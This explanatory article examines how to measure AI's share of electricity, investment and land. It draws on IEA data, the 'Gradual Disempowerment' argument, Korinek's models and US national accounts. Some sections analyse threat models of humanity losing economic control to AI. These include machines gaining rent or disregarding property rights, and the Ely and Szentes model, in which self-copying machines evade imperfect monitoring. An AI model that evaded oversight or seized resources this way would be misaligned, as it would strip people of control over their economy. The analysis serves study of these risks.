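# Measuring the Share of Energy, Capital, Water and Land That Goes to AI

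## What the shares are and why people propose to track them

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centres, buildings full of computers that draw electricity around the clock, occupy land, often need water for cooling and cost a great deal to build. Homes, farms and factories use the same resources. The AI share of a resource is the part of a national or world total that goes into building and running AI. Grid planners want these figures because power lines and power plants take longer to build than data centres. A more speculative reason to track the shares is that if machines take a growing part of an economy's resources, people may be losing control of that economy, and the shares might show this early.

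The world's data centres used an estimated 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). This figure is from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026) puts the world's total consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours, which makes the data centres' share 1.7%.

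In *Energy demand from AI*, the IEA attributes about 60% of a modern data centre's electricity use to servers and up to about 5% each to storage and networking equipment. Cooling takes from 7% in efficient large facilities to over 30% in less efficient ones that companies run for themselves. Backup power, lighting and office equipment count too. The numerator excludes electricity used by chip factories and by people's phones and laptops. The denominator is all electricity consumption, which excludes other energy such as petrol in cars and gas in boilers, so data centres' share of all energy is smaller.

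The IEA models this numerator from server shipments, since nobody meters it directly. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the agency calls the data on the sector patchy. For Amazon, one of the largest operators, IEA analysts had to infer electricity use from water figures.

### Kinds of share

The 1.7% covers all data centre use, including email, film streaming and company payrolls. AI's share is considerably smaller. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres, meaning those with large numbers of servers carrying specialised AI chips, to more than triple their consumption to about 465 terawatt-hours by 2030. This implies that they used roughly 150 terawatt-hours in 2025, or half a percent of world electricity. Their consumption grew 50% that year, against 17% for all data centres, so they accounted for about 50 of the 70 terawatt-hours the sector added. Treating the data centre share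 as AI's share therefore overstates AI's electricity use about threefold and understates its growth. The AI-focused figures are also inexact, because the term refers to a site's equipment, and these sites can run other work while ordinary data centres can run AI.

Electricity use and capital expenditure (the money that companies spend on long-lived things such as buildings and chips) are flows, measured per year. Land and existing data centres are stocks, measured at a point in time. The stock of data centres can keep growing even if capital expenditure halves in a bad year. For 2026, the leading hyperscalers (the few companies that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) and some newer cloud firms have announced capital expenditure of $715 billion, a rise of 75%. The IEA compares this with the slightly less than $600 billion that the entire US energy sector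 invested in 2024. The $715 billion is a yearly flow, so it does not measure how much of the world's capital AI already occupies. Measuring that would mean comparing many years of building with every house, road and factory in existence.

Data centres account for a larger share of newly added electricity use than of total use. World electricity consumption grew by 3% in 2025, or about 830 terawatt-hours. Data centres added 70 terawatt-hours, which was 8% of the growth and five times their share of total consumption. The share of new use reacts faster, which makes it attractive as a warning signal, but it also fluctuates for reasons unrelated to AI. In a year when world demand barely grew, the same 70 terawatt-hours could have been most of the growth. Readers of the headline sector figures may miss data centres altogether. *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy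 demand* shows that the IEA counts them within buildings, a sector that accounted for nearly 45% of the 2025 increase and also includes air conditioners, heat pumps and household appliances.

World and national averages also hide large regional differences, because data centres are more clustered than, for instance, electric cars. According to the IEA, data centres used about 540 kilowatt-hours per person in the United States in 2024 and less than one in Africa. By January 2026, the Texas grid operator had requests to connect over 230 gigawatts of large new loads, mostly data centres, while the state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Developers will not build all of that, and the requests do not measure current electricity use. But data centres can be the main issue for a local grid even when they use less than 2% of the world's electricity.

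Data centres' projected share of world electricity demand remains low. In April 2026 the IEA expected them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the total. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) reports that by November the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario put their 2030 use at roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours. A 3% share does not by itself suggest that people are losing control of the economy, so that concern also depends on an argument about why economies serve people.

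### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made that argument at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They hypothesized that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover or a plot by AI systems. The economic part of the argument is roughly as follows.

Economies today serve people fairly well, largely because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year), and by Kulveit and colleagues' figures, payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. So people supply most of the work and most of the demand. For example, someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and because the buyer can also earn money by doing useful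 work. People also steer the economy deliberately, through boycotts and strikes for example, but Kulveit and colleagues think this matters less than everyday choices about what to buy and what work to do.

AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the thinking around them; a calculator still requires somebody who knows what to calculate. A system that could do nearly all cognitive work would leave people no such role. Firms that insisted on human workers and human oversight would then lose business to firms that did not. Companies and students would stop investing in skills they expected machines to take over, which would speed up the replacement of workers. As wages disappeared, so would the consumer spending that guides what producers make. AI systems would also take over decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment, at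 a speed and scale that people could not supervise.

AI systems, or the businesses that run on them, could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials because they would use these resources more profitably. The economist Anton Korinek has built formal models of this kind of competition. Governments might redistribute the gains, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could weaken citizens' political influence. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, they argue, has less reason to listen to citizens who depend on its payments than a state that relies on their labour.

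The paper's figures on spending and wages support the first step in this chain, that economies now run on human labour and human demand. The later steps are a forecast, conditional on AI that can replace people almost everywhere, and the paper supports them with mechanisms and historical analogies rather than measurements.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, and may become richer, through shares, state transfers or a basic income, but they have less and less say in economic decisions. GDP would look strong. In the extreme case, almost all activity might go into AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure for purposes that mean nothing to anyone. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy on paper, because scarce resources have become too expensive or suppliers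 have stopped maintaining the infrastructure that human life depends on. A rising AI share of electricity or investment would be consistent with either outcome, but people would face shortages only in absolute disempowerment.

Besides the labour share of GDP, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, counted as its own category rather than as labour or capital. They also suggest measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the scale of AI spending that no person supervises, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people. These metrics all concern who earns or who decides, and they don't include AI's share of electricity, investment, water or land. Using those shares as indicators is a further step, which turns the paper's point about competition for resources into something measurable. They are appealing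 because utilities and companies already record electricity use and spending, while nobody keeps a register of corporate decisions made by AI, but being easier to measure doesn't make them valid indicators. Even the paper's own metrics have critics. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, treats the choice of indicators as an open problem and describes it as the project its author most wants to do but is not pursuing.

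### What there is to lose

Human economic control means people's ability to command income, to decide what resources are used for, and to reverse those decisions later. Reversal matters because a bad allocation of land that voters can undo in five years is a different kind of problem from one they can never undo. The first two parts of the definition follow Kulveit and colleagues, who call people disempowered when they can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The third comes from their warning that disempowerment could damage the means by which societies correct their mistakes.

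*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) uses a narrower definition of human economic power, the fraction of all labour income that goes to humans. The rest goes to the labour of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any work that people do). In the paper's model, human wages fall exponentially as machine labour expands, and human economic power falls to zero. This definition has the advantage of giving a single number, but it leaves out income from capital and political control. A country whose citizens all lived comfortably on dividends and voted on what to build would score zero.

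People can keep some of the three parts while losing others. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the example of the English monarchy in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Kings began by owning everything and ended as figureheads with little freedom to act. People who nominally owned a huge machine economy that they did not understand might likewise have an income but no decisions to make. Labour also affects whether losses can be reversed, because someone who can work can lose everything and start again. In a world where work is worth nothing, someone who has only capital and loses it may never recover.

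It also matters who loses control. Most people could lose it to a few owners of AI, the danger that Kulveit and colleagues say earlier debate has concentrated on. Or humanity as a whole, owners included, could lose it to systems that nobody effectively directs. The first may lead to the second, since Duvenaud expects the end of valuable human labour to push towards oligarchy first. The two would still need different remedies, and a resource share cannot be used to tell them apart, because a data centre uses the same electricity whether it serves a million patients, one billionaire or no one.

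### The inference

The inference is that if the AI share of a resource rises, then human economic control falls. This depends on several steps, any of which could fail.

AI can take a larger share of a resource without leaving less for people. In 2025, the data centre share of world electricity rose from about 1.5% to 1.7%, while electricity for everything else grew by around 760 terawatt-hours. If AI's share of some resource went from 2% to 20% while the total doubled, the amount left for other uses would still grow by more than 60%. The follow-up post lists a broader version of this among the common objections, that the total may grow faster than the human share shrinks. This objection is strong for electricity but much weaker for land, since the total hardly grows, and it does not address relative disempowerment, in which everyone gets richer anyway.

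People would also have to lose the proceeds. They might keep pace by owning the machines, for instance through index funds, which hold a small piece of every large company. That works only for those who have something to invest, and only while property rights hold. The post's author expects that property rights will not hold by default. Duvenaud is less sure and concedes that he cannot decisively explain why people could not keep collecting a small rent forever.

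A growing share does not show that people have lost the power to stop AI's expansion. Data centres' electricity use rose in 2025, but opponents and regulators still blocked or delayed 20 US data centre projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, in the second quarter alone, according to figures that the IEA cites.

The inference can also fail in the opposite case, where people lose control while AI's share barely changes. Energy use per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. The IEA estimates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. AI could answer most of the world's questions, or make most of its purchasing decisions, with little effect on the electricity statistics.

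Timing also matters if the share is meant to give a warning. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects a long and fairly comfortable period in which services get cheap and people live well while the machine economy keeps doubling. He expects competition for some basic resource ("Maybe it's land, maybe it's power") to start only after that, and he thinks people may have lost the contest for political influence well before then.

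## Economic models of people and machines competing for resources

Economists have written several small mathematical models of this competition. Most of the numbers in them are illustrative, so the models are not forecasts. They are useful for working out what it would mean for people if machines used a rising share of resources, under clearly stated assumptions.

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) contains the model that bears most directly on resource shares. Korinek treats people and machines alike, whereas standard economics treats people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. In his model, both absorb resources, meaning they use up part of the economy's output to maintain, improve and multiply themselves. A person absorbs food and housing, and a machine absorbs electricity, spare parts and new chips. Both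 supply labour in return.

### Korinek's model

In the simplest version, the economy makes one all-purpose good according to this formula:

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Y is total output in a period, L_h is the number of people, and L_m is the number of machines. A_h is the amount of work one person does, and A_m is the amount one machine does. The formula adds human and machine work together, so a machine can replace a person at any job. T is a fixed factor, a resource such as land whose supply nobody can increase. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on T. In a competitive market, the owners of T receive the fraction α of output as rent, and the remaining 1−α pays for work.

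The subsistence need s_h is the output that one person must absorb for the human population to stay constant, and s_m is the corresponding amount for a machine. Either population grows if its members absorb more than this on average and shrinks if they absorb less. Thomas Malthus applied this logic to people in 1798, arguing that population grows until everybody has just enough to survive.

In a steady state both populations are constant, so their combined needs equal the economy's output: s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y. Many combinations of people and machines satisfy this equation. Korinek's frontier consists of the efficient ones, where the economy could not support more people without having fewer machines, or the reverse.

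### A worked example

Suppose T = 1, α = 1/2, A_h = s_h = 1 and A_m/s_m = 4. A machine then does four times as much work as a person for each unit of output it absorbs.

Let z be the share of output Y that machines absorb. Machines get zY and do 4zY of work with it. People get (1−z)Y. Each person needs one unit of output and does one unit of work, so there are (1−z)Y people doing (1−z)Y of work. Output is the square root of total work, so Y = √((1+3z)Y), which simplifies to Y = 1 + 3z. The number of people is therefore L_h = (1+3z)(1−z).

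| Machines' share of output | Output | Number of people | Wage per person | Part of T that people own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | all |
| 1/3 | 2 | 4/3 | 1/4 | all |
| 1/2 | 5/2 | 5/4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 1 | 1/6 | 5/9 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | – | none |

Without machines, the economy supports a population of 1. As machines arrive, both output and the population grow. The population peaks when machines absorb one third of output, a point Korinek calls the human maximum. Output has then doubled, and the rest of it supports a third more people than the economy did without machines. Beyond this point, output keeps growing but the population falls. When machines absorb two thirds of output, the population is back to 1, although output has tripled. Output is highest when there are only machines, which absorb all of it. Korinek describes this as a well-functioning economy in which machines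 produce only for machines, and rejects as a fallacy the idea that an economy needs people to buy its goods.

So as the machine share rises, people gain at first and lose later, and the share alone does not show where the turning point is. The turning point depends on how much work machines do, relative to people, per unit of output they absorb. If this ratio were ten instead of four, people would do best with machines absorbing 44% of output. A machine share of 40% would be past the peak at a ratio of four but short of it at a ratio of ten. If the ratio were below two, people would do best with no machines. Nobody has measured this ratio for real AI systems.

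The Malthusian assumption looks wrong for rich countries, where people don't have more children whenever they can afford to, but the hump does not depend on that assumption. If the human population stays at 1 and the machines still absorb just what they need, income per person rises from 1 to a peak of 1.25 when machines absorb 37.5% of output, then falls back to 1 when they absorb two thirds. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) allows for versions like this and treats the Malthusian one as relevant mainly to less developed countries.

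### Ownership of the fixed factor

The point where the economy settles depends on who owns T. At the human maximum, people own all of it. They earn only 1/3 from work, but they also collect a rent of 1 from T, which together pay for the 4/3 that people absorb. Machines earn exactly their upkeep. Korinek describes this either as people owning everything, including the machines, or as machines being "emancipated but broke".

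People who own all of T have no reason to add machines beyond this point, since each one would absorb more output than it adds. The economy moves past it when machines receive even a small part of the rent. If they receive a fifth of the rent, they eventually absorb half of all output, because the extra income buys more machines, which also earn wages. If they receive four ninths, they absorb two thirds of output.

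The human maximum is a maximum only for people as a group. A person who owns no part of T lives on wages, and the wage falls from half of what a person needs in the economy without machines to a quarter at the human maximum. The model does not specify how people divide the rent among themselves.

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018), which presented a second version of the model a few months later, lists ways in which machines could come to command resources without being conscious. Within the system of property rights, they might start out with some wealth, or accumulate it because they are more productive or more patient than people. Outside that system, they might extract rents through superior intelligence, or take resources by force. Computer viruses already operate outside it on a small scale, by using other people's machines without paying.

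### Three ways for people to survive

For a more general version of the model, with many goods, Korinek states that if machines keep getting more productive forever, the value of human work and the number of people both fall towards zero, unless at least one of three conditions holds.

- People stay at the human maximum, meaning that machines have no property rights.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors needed to make the things people consume.
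- Human labour is essential for making at least one thing that machines cannot do without.

The condition about property protects people but not their wages. In the worked example, the wage at the human maximum is one divided by the machines' productivity advantage, so it shrinks towards zero as machines improve, and people live almost entirely on rent. The condition about fixed factors would hold if, for example, machines ran on desert sunlight and minerals that people had no other use for. It fails if machines need farmland or river water. The condition about human labour holds today, because people still build and repair the power plants, chip factories and data centres that AI runs on. It would no longer protect people if robots could do that work.

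The proposition describes a limit and gives no dates. It also depends on the assumption that machine productivity grows without end while T stays fixed.

### Signs in the present economy

Korinek listed developments that would be consistent with machines becoming economic agents. Prices would rise for what machines most need, such as programmers and land in Silicon Valley. Labour's share of income would fall. The goods machines absorb would get cheaper faster than the goods people absorb, which take more human labour to produce. Growth and real interest rates would therefore be higher when measured in machines' goods than in people's. The last item in the January version of the list was rising savings by information technology companies, which the September version changed to a growing accumulation of resources in the high-tech sector.

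Korinek sees technology companies as early versions of such agents. They absorb large amounts of resources to maintain and improve themselves, and their shareholders have limited control over them. As an example, an article from the Darden School of Business, where Korinek taught, cites the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. It also reports Korinek's estimate that the machine economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human economy almost stagnated.

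These signs are weak evidence. An ordinary software boom would also raise programmers' pay and the price of land near their offices. Economists have many explanations for a falling labour share, and AI was doing very little of the world's work in 2018. Programmers' pay could fall as AI learns to program, so this sign might reverse just as machines come to depend less on human labour. The list is most useful as a set of things to measure. Most of them concern prices and incomes, unlike the shares of electricity or water.

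### The return of scarcity

Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz extended the argument about fixed factors. The Darden School of Business summarises their conclusion as a modern version of the Malthusian catastrophe, in which superintelligent entities control a growing share of scarce resources and push most people below subsistence.

When a machine that can replace a worker enters the economy, output rises by the amount the machine earns. Labour also becomes more plentiful relative to everything else, so existing workers' wages fall, and the owners of whatever labour works with, such as buildings or land, gain exactly what the workers lose. Whether wages recover depends on whether people can make more of that other input. If it is ordinary capital, high returns attract investment, and new factories and offices can bring wages back to where they were. Labour's share of income would still go to zero,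 but workers would be no poorer. If it is land, the supply is fixed, so wages stay down and the landowners keep the gain.

Korinek and Stiglitz, like Duvenaud, place fierce competition for land and energy after a comfortable period, because machines would at first mostly need things that people hardly use, such as silicon. The human population could shrink without starvation if more and more people decided they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

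A tax on land does not reduce the amount of land, so a government can tax rent and give the money to workers without shrinking the economy. In this argument, the total gain from the machines is larger than the workers' loss, so everyone could in principle be better off, but the outcome again depends on who receives the rent.

### What fixed factors do to wages

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the path of wages in more detail. They divide human work into tiny tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to perform them. As computing improves, machines can take over more of the tasks. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises wages, but it also displaces workers, which lowers them. Meanwhile, investment adds to the stock of capital, which makes the remaining human tasks scarcer and better paid. Wages therefore depend on how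 fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

In the "business-as-usual" simulation, machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at roughly 2% a year, and wages rise forever. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse shortly before full automation. If full automation takes only five years, they collapse after about three years. Output grows by 18% a year once labour is no longer scarce.

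Those simulations leave out fixed factors, which could be minerals or matter in general. Korinek and Suh rerun the business-as-usual case with a fixed factor that receives just 10% of the economy's income. Wages now peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour has lost all its scarcity value, even though there are always some tasks that machines cannot do. This happens because each extra factory or computer has less of the fixed factor to work with and so earns less. Investment eventually stops being worthwhile while automation continues, so automation outpaces the accumulation of capital. With the parameters of their main simulations, a worker whose labour has lost its scarcity value earns 0.5 units of output without the fixed factor, but in the long run only 0.14 with it.

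The fixed factor's share of income stays at 10% throughout because the production function chosen for the model guarantees it. Someone who tracked only the share of income going to owners of land and minerals would see no change while wages collapsed.

Korinek and Suh also describe three ways to support wages. Automating research could speed up technological progress enough to raise all incomes, including wages. Societies could reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the economy would forgo a growing part of the output it could have produced.

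### Chips are not land

Although companies compete hard for AI chips, Korinek and Suh treat chips and the factories that make them as ordinary capital rather than a fixed factor, because people can build more. They expect computing power to earn very high returns during an adjustment period that may be long, and the same returns as any other capital afterwards. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) shows that even a physically fixed stock of computing power earns a lasting rent only if there is a binding limit on how much work it can process. A high chip price is therefore poor evidence that machines have reached a permanent limit.

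In the same paper's model, cheaper AI can make land more or less expensive. The model has an automated good and a good in fixed supply. If the automated good gets cheaper and people spend less on it in total, they use the money left over to bid up the price of the fixed good. If they buy so much more of the automated good that their total spending on it rises, they have less to spend on the fixed good, and its rent can fall. Predicting the effect therefore requires knowing how much people spend on AI services, not just the price of those services. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* also tracks who owns the fixed good, as Korinek's model does, because demand determines only the size of the rent, not who gets it.

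### Machines that copy themselves

In Korinek's model, machines gain resources because they obtain part of the rent. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents a model in which people end up with nothing even though machines own no property and people can unplug any machine they like. Firms own every machine and decide how much electricity each one gets.

The model economy has two inputs, hardware and a fixed supply of electricity. Software on each machine divides the machine's output between new machines and goods for people. A machine with the setting h first makes h copies of itself, including its software, and uses its remaining capacity to make consumer goods. Hardware lasts one round, so the efficient machine makes exactly one replacement. If a copying error produces a machine with a slightly higher h, that machine leaves more descendants than the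 others, and the question is whether the market stops it from spreading.

The market can stop the spread of machines that copy themselves too much if buyers can see each machine's software perfectly. Nobody pays for such machines, so giving them much electricity is unprofitable, and they die out. If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, the faster copiers spread until machines make only machines.

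In the intermediate case, buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies a machine made, and they can reject machines with suspicious signals. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome is still unstable if the signal is even slightly imperfect. The only stable outcome is the one in which people consume nothing.

The proof compares the advantage a machine gains from a small deviation with the risk of detection. Suppose the signal is never off by more than 0.1 copies and its errors follow a triangular distribution, so that large errors are rarer than small ones. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is then detected only about 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers destroy all of its offspring whenever this happens, it leaves about 1.005 copies on average, compared with exactly 1 for an efficient machine. For very small deviations, the risk of detection shrinks faster than the advantage does, so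 better monitoring reduces the size of the deviations that get through but never stops all of them.

This model makes it hard to use resource shares or prices as a warning. All production runs on machines, so they use 100% of the electricity in both the good and the bad outcome. The price of electricity is positive in the good outcome and zero in the bad one, which is the opposite of Korinek's sign, in which the things machines need become more expensive. Only the division of output between new machines and goods for people separates the two outcomes.

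Economists have questioned how much the result depends on its assumptions. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggested three changes to the model. Rising costs could slow machines that only reproduce. Firms could offer machines better contracts, whereas in the model people can only defend themselves by removing the mutants they detect. Different kinds of machines might multiply at one another's expense instead of people's. The mutants would also become common before people ran out of consumer goods, and people who saw shortages developing would presumably do more than keep trading. Ely and Szentes analyse whether a small number of mutants can start to spread, and they leave out governments.

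Their premise that buyers cannot fully understand the machines is harder to dismiss. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that developers routinely build AI systems whose goals and behaviour are opaque, and nobody can be sure what they are optimising. Hadfield and Koh cite Ely and Szentes as an example of how prices could fail in an economy with AI agents, in a chapter mostly about open questions.

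### Property, energy and missing data

AI systems have no legal title to land or other property, so on Korinek's terms the world should be at the human maximum or short of it, where more machines are good for people as a group. This is a strong objection to reading today's rising AI shares as a loss, but it is weaker as a guarantee for the future. If a company held land and power plants and reinvested everything in computing, and its shareholders could not make it pay out, the effect would be much like machine ownership. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a 2026 survey of policies, also raises the possibility that conflict over energy, land or minerals could lead sufficiently capable AI to disregard human property rights. It then assumes that this does not happen, since no redistribution policy would matter if it did.

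Governments could also try to keep the rent going to people. Korinek suggested regular subsistence payments, measures to steer technological progress, and a "human reservation" of property that people could use but not freely sell. The restriction on selling addresses the worry that people are less patient than machines and would accept a high price now for land their descendants will need. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect taxes on human consumption to work well while AI mainly replaces workers, but to raise too little once autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of resources. A government would then have to tax the AI systems, and as with harvesting a forest, taking more now would leave less to grow. In their analysis, the best tax rate depends on people's discount rate, which measures how much they prefer consumption today to consumption later and is commonly put at around 4% a year.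 In a simple case, the best tax rate equals the discount rate.

Another objection is that the supply of energy is not really fixed. Korinek's slides list energy next to land as an example of T, and Ely and Szentes fix the supply of electricity outright. But Korinek and Suh count power plants as capital and call only things like land, minerals and sunlight "fixed". They seem right, at least over a period of years, since people keep building power plants. In the worked example, doubling T doubles everything else at any given machine share, so machines could absorb two thirds of output alongside a population of 2 instead of 1. If machines absorbed 99% of output, though, T would have to be about 25 times as large just to keep the population at 1. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* mentions in a footnote that some people expect the AI economy to operate entirely in space,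 in which case it would not need to compete with people for resources on Earth.

The biggest practical weakness of these models is that they do not measure how much of any resource AI actually absorbs, although other economists, such as William Nordhaus, have tested related ideas about growth on real data. This is reasonable in theoretical work like Korinek's, where the share is a result of the model, but other modellers simply pick a number. In *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, Qian and Liu (2025) simulate an economy in which people and AI agents divide a fixed stock of resources, and they set AI's share at 5%. They justify this by noting that AI adoption in China is broad but immature, which does not imply 5% or any other figure. They also set AI's share of capital at 15%, because 15% of Chinese enterprises had adopted generative AI, and use 10% to calibrate how productive AI is. The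 adoption rate is weak evidence of AI's share of capital, because the buildings and lorries of a company that uses a chatbot are not AI capital.

Korinek made one rough attempt at measurement, using the US national accounts for the second quarter of 2018. Korinek treated consumption as what people absorb (68% of GDP), investment as what machines absorb (18%), and government spending as shared (17%). (These add up to more than 100% because the United States imports more than it exports.) The 18% covers machines of every kind and includes new houses, which are for people. Korinek also warned of a large undercount. Most of what AI systems and technology companies absorb, such as the electricity to run a data centre, counts as a business expense, which GDP leaves out to avoid double counting.

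## AI's share of investment and GDP in the national accounts

Korinek's 18% figure covered all machines and new houses in the United States. AI's share is harder to isolate because the national accounts have no separate category for it. Statisticians classify purchases by type, so a server that trains AI models falls into the same category as an office laptop. To estimate AI's share, researchers take a broad category and subtract what they estimate people would have bought without AI.

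### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, adds up three kinds of private spending in the United States and divides the total by GDP.

The calculation starts with business spending on computers and related equipment, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the US national accounts, reports every quarter. Epoch measures this spending as a share of GDP from 2015 to 2022, extends the trend to the present, and attributes all spending above the trend to AI. For example, if the trend predicted 0.4% of GDP and businesses spent 0.9%, Epoch would attribute the difference, 0.5% of GDP, to AI.

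Figures for data centre construction come from a Census Bureau survey of building work. The survey has a separate category for data centres, but it does not distinguish AI data centres from the rest.

Spending on networking equipment, such as the switches that connect servers, is harder to estimate because the official category also includes telecoms and office networks. Epoch bases its estimate on one supplier, Arista. In the third quarter of 2025, Arista had 19% of the world market for Ethernet switches in data centres, and 91% of its switch revenue came from data centres. Dividing Arista's data centre revenue by its market share gives a world market of about $36 billion a year. Epoch assigns 70% of this to the United States, roughly $25 billion, and adds an estimate for a rival type of switch that Nvidia sells. This is the least certain step, but $25 billion is less than 0.1% of US GDP,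 so even a large error would hardly change the result.

*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts AI's part at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or around $250 billion a year. All computing infrastructure came to about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022. Epoch AI's overview page *AI data centers* gives 1.4% for the same quarter.

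Epoch lists several weaknesses in its estimate. The AI figure would be too high if some of the above-trend spending went on ordinary business computers, and too low if companies cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI. The estimate leaves out everything that American companies build abroad. It also uses current prices, so it understates growth in the amount of computing, because chips keep improving, and overstates growth in construction, where costs have risen. Current prices are still the right choice for measuring a share of spending.

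Some independent evidence supports attributing the excess to AI. Since mid-2023, computer spending has risen in step with US imports of AI chips and with Nvidia's revenue from American customers. But Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, that estimates based on a pre-2023 trend become less reliable over time as other changes affect computer spending.

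### What the companies report

Company accounts are more up to date than Epoch's figure. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The total rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects more than $800 billion in 2026.

The newest quarterly results are consistent with this. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest of these companies, excluding Oracle, spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Together they plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because demand weakened.

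These totals cover spending worldwide and include things that have little to do with AI, so they don't measure AI's share either. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the quarter, of which $51.1 billion was for its cloud division. Much of the rest goes to warehouses and delivery. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking made up only about a third of the value of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) estimated that about 75% of the big five's spending was tied to AI. On that estimate, $800 billion of capital expenditure would include about $600 billion for AI.

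Company accounts also omit some AI spending. Hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres from developers, whose construction spending does not appear in the hyperscalers' capital expenditure. Meta, for example, has committed to pay only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the facilities from 2028 and 2029. Adding the developers' spending to the hyperscalers' would fix this, provided the total excludes the rent.

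### Broader counts and a projection

Jessica Rindels and other Goldman Sachs economists expect total AI investment in the United States to approach $600 billion in 2026, or almost 2% of GDP, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *事关AI支出激增影响，高盛：多头和空头都判断错了* (2026). This is more than double Epoch's 0.8%. Part of the gap is due to timing, since Epoch's figure is for the first quarter and spending has risen quickly since then. The rest presumably comes from differences in what Goldman and Epoch count as AI investment.

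A wide enough definition doubles the share again. Apricitas, an economics newsletter, combined data centres, computers and all software and got over $1 trillion a year, about 3.5% of US GDP. Most of that is software, which now includes a lot of AI work but also payroll systems and video games.

Van Nieuwerburgh starts from the cost of building a data centre. A 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt: $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion (about two thirds) for IT equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh then estimates that developers will complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, and will by then have begun paying for another 118 gigawatts. This brings estimated spending to $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, which is a larger share than American railway or telecom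 investment reached in earlier booms.

| Spending counted | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| AI's part of computers, data centre construction and networking, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 0.8% |
| All computing infrastructure, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 1.4–1.5% |
| AI investment, 2026 forecast (Goldman Sachs) | almost 2% |
| Data centres, computers and all software (Apricitas) | 3.5% |
| Projected data centre buildout, yearly average for 2025–2032 (Van Nieuwerburgh) | 3.6% |

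The projection is less reliable than the rest of the table because it depends on developers' plans. The United States had only about 50 gigawatts of data centres in operation when Van Nieuwerburgh published the first draft in March 2026. That draft projected $8.2 trillion and 2.8% of GDP, so the estimate rose by more than a quarter in six months. The projected average also implies that most of the spending is still to come. If AI investment were 2% of GDP in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to average about 4.2% over the following six years.

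All of these shares are far below one third of output, the point at which people began to lose out in the worked example of Korinek's model. However, the real turning point is unknown, and investment leaves out AI's running costs.

### Three denominators

How large the boom looks depends on the total it is compared with. Goldman's $600 billion is almost 2% of GDP but more than 10% of business investment in buildings, equipment and software. The big five's capital expenditure is on course to exceed 100% of their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment.

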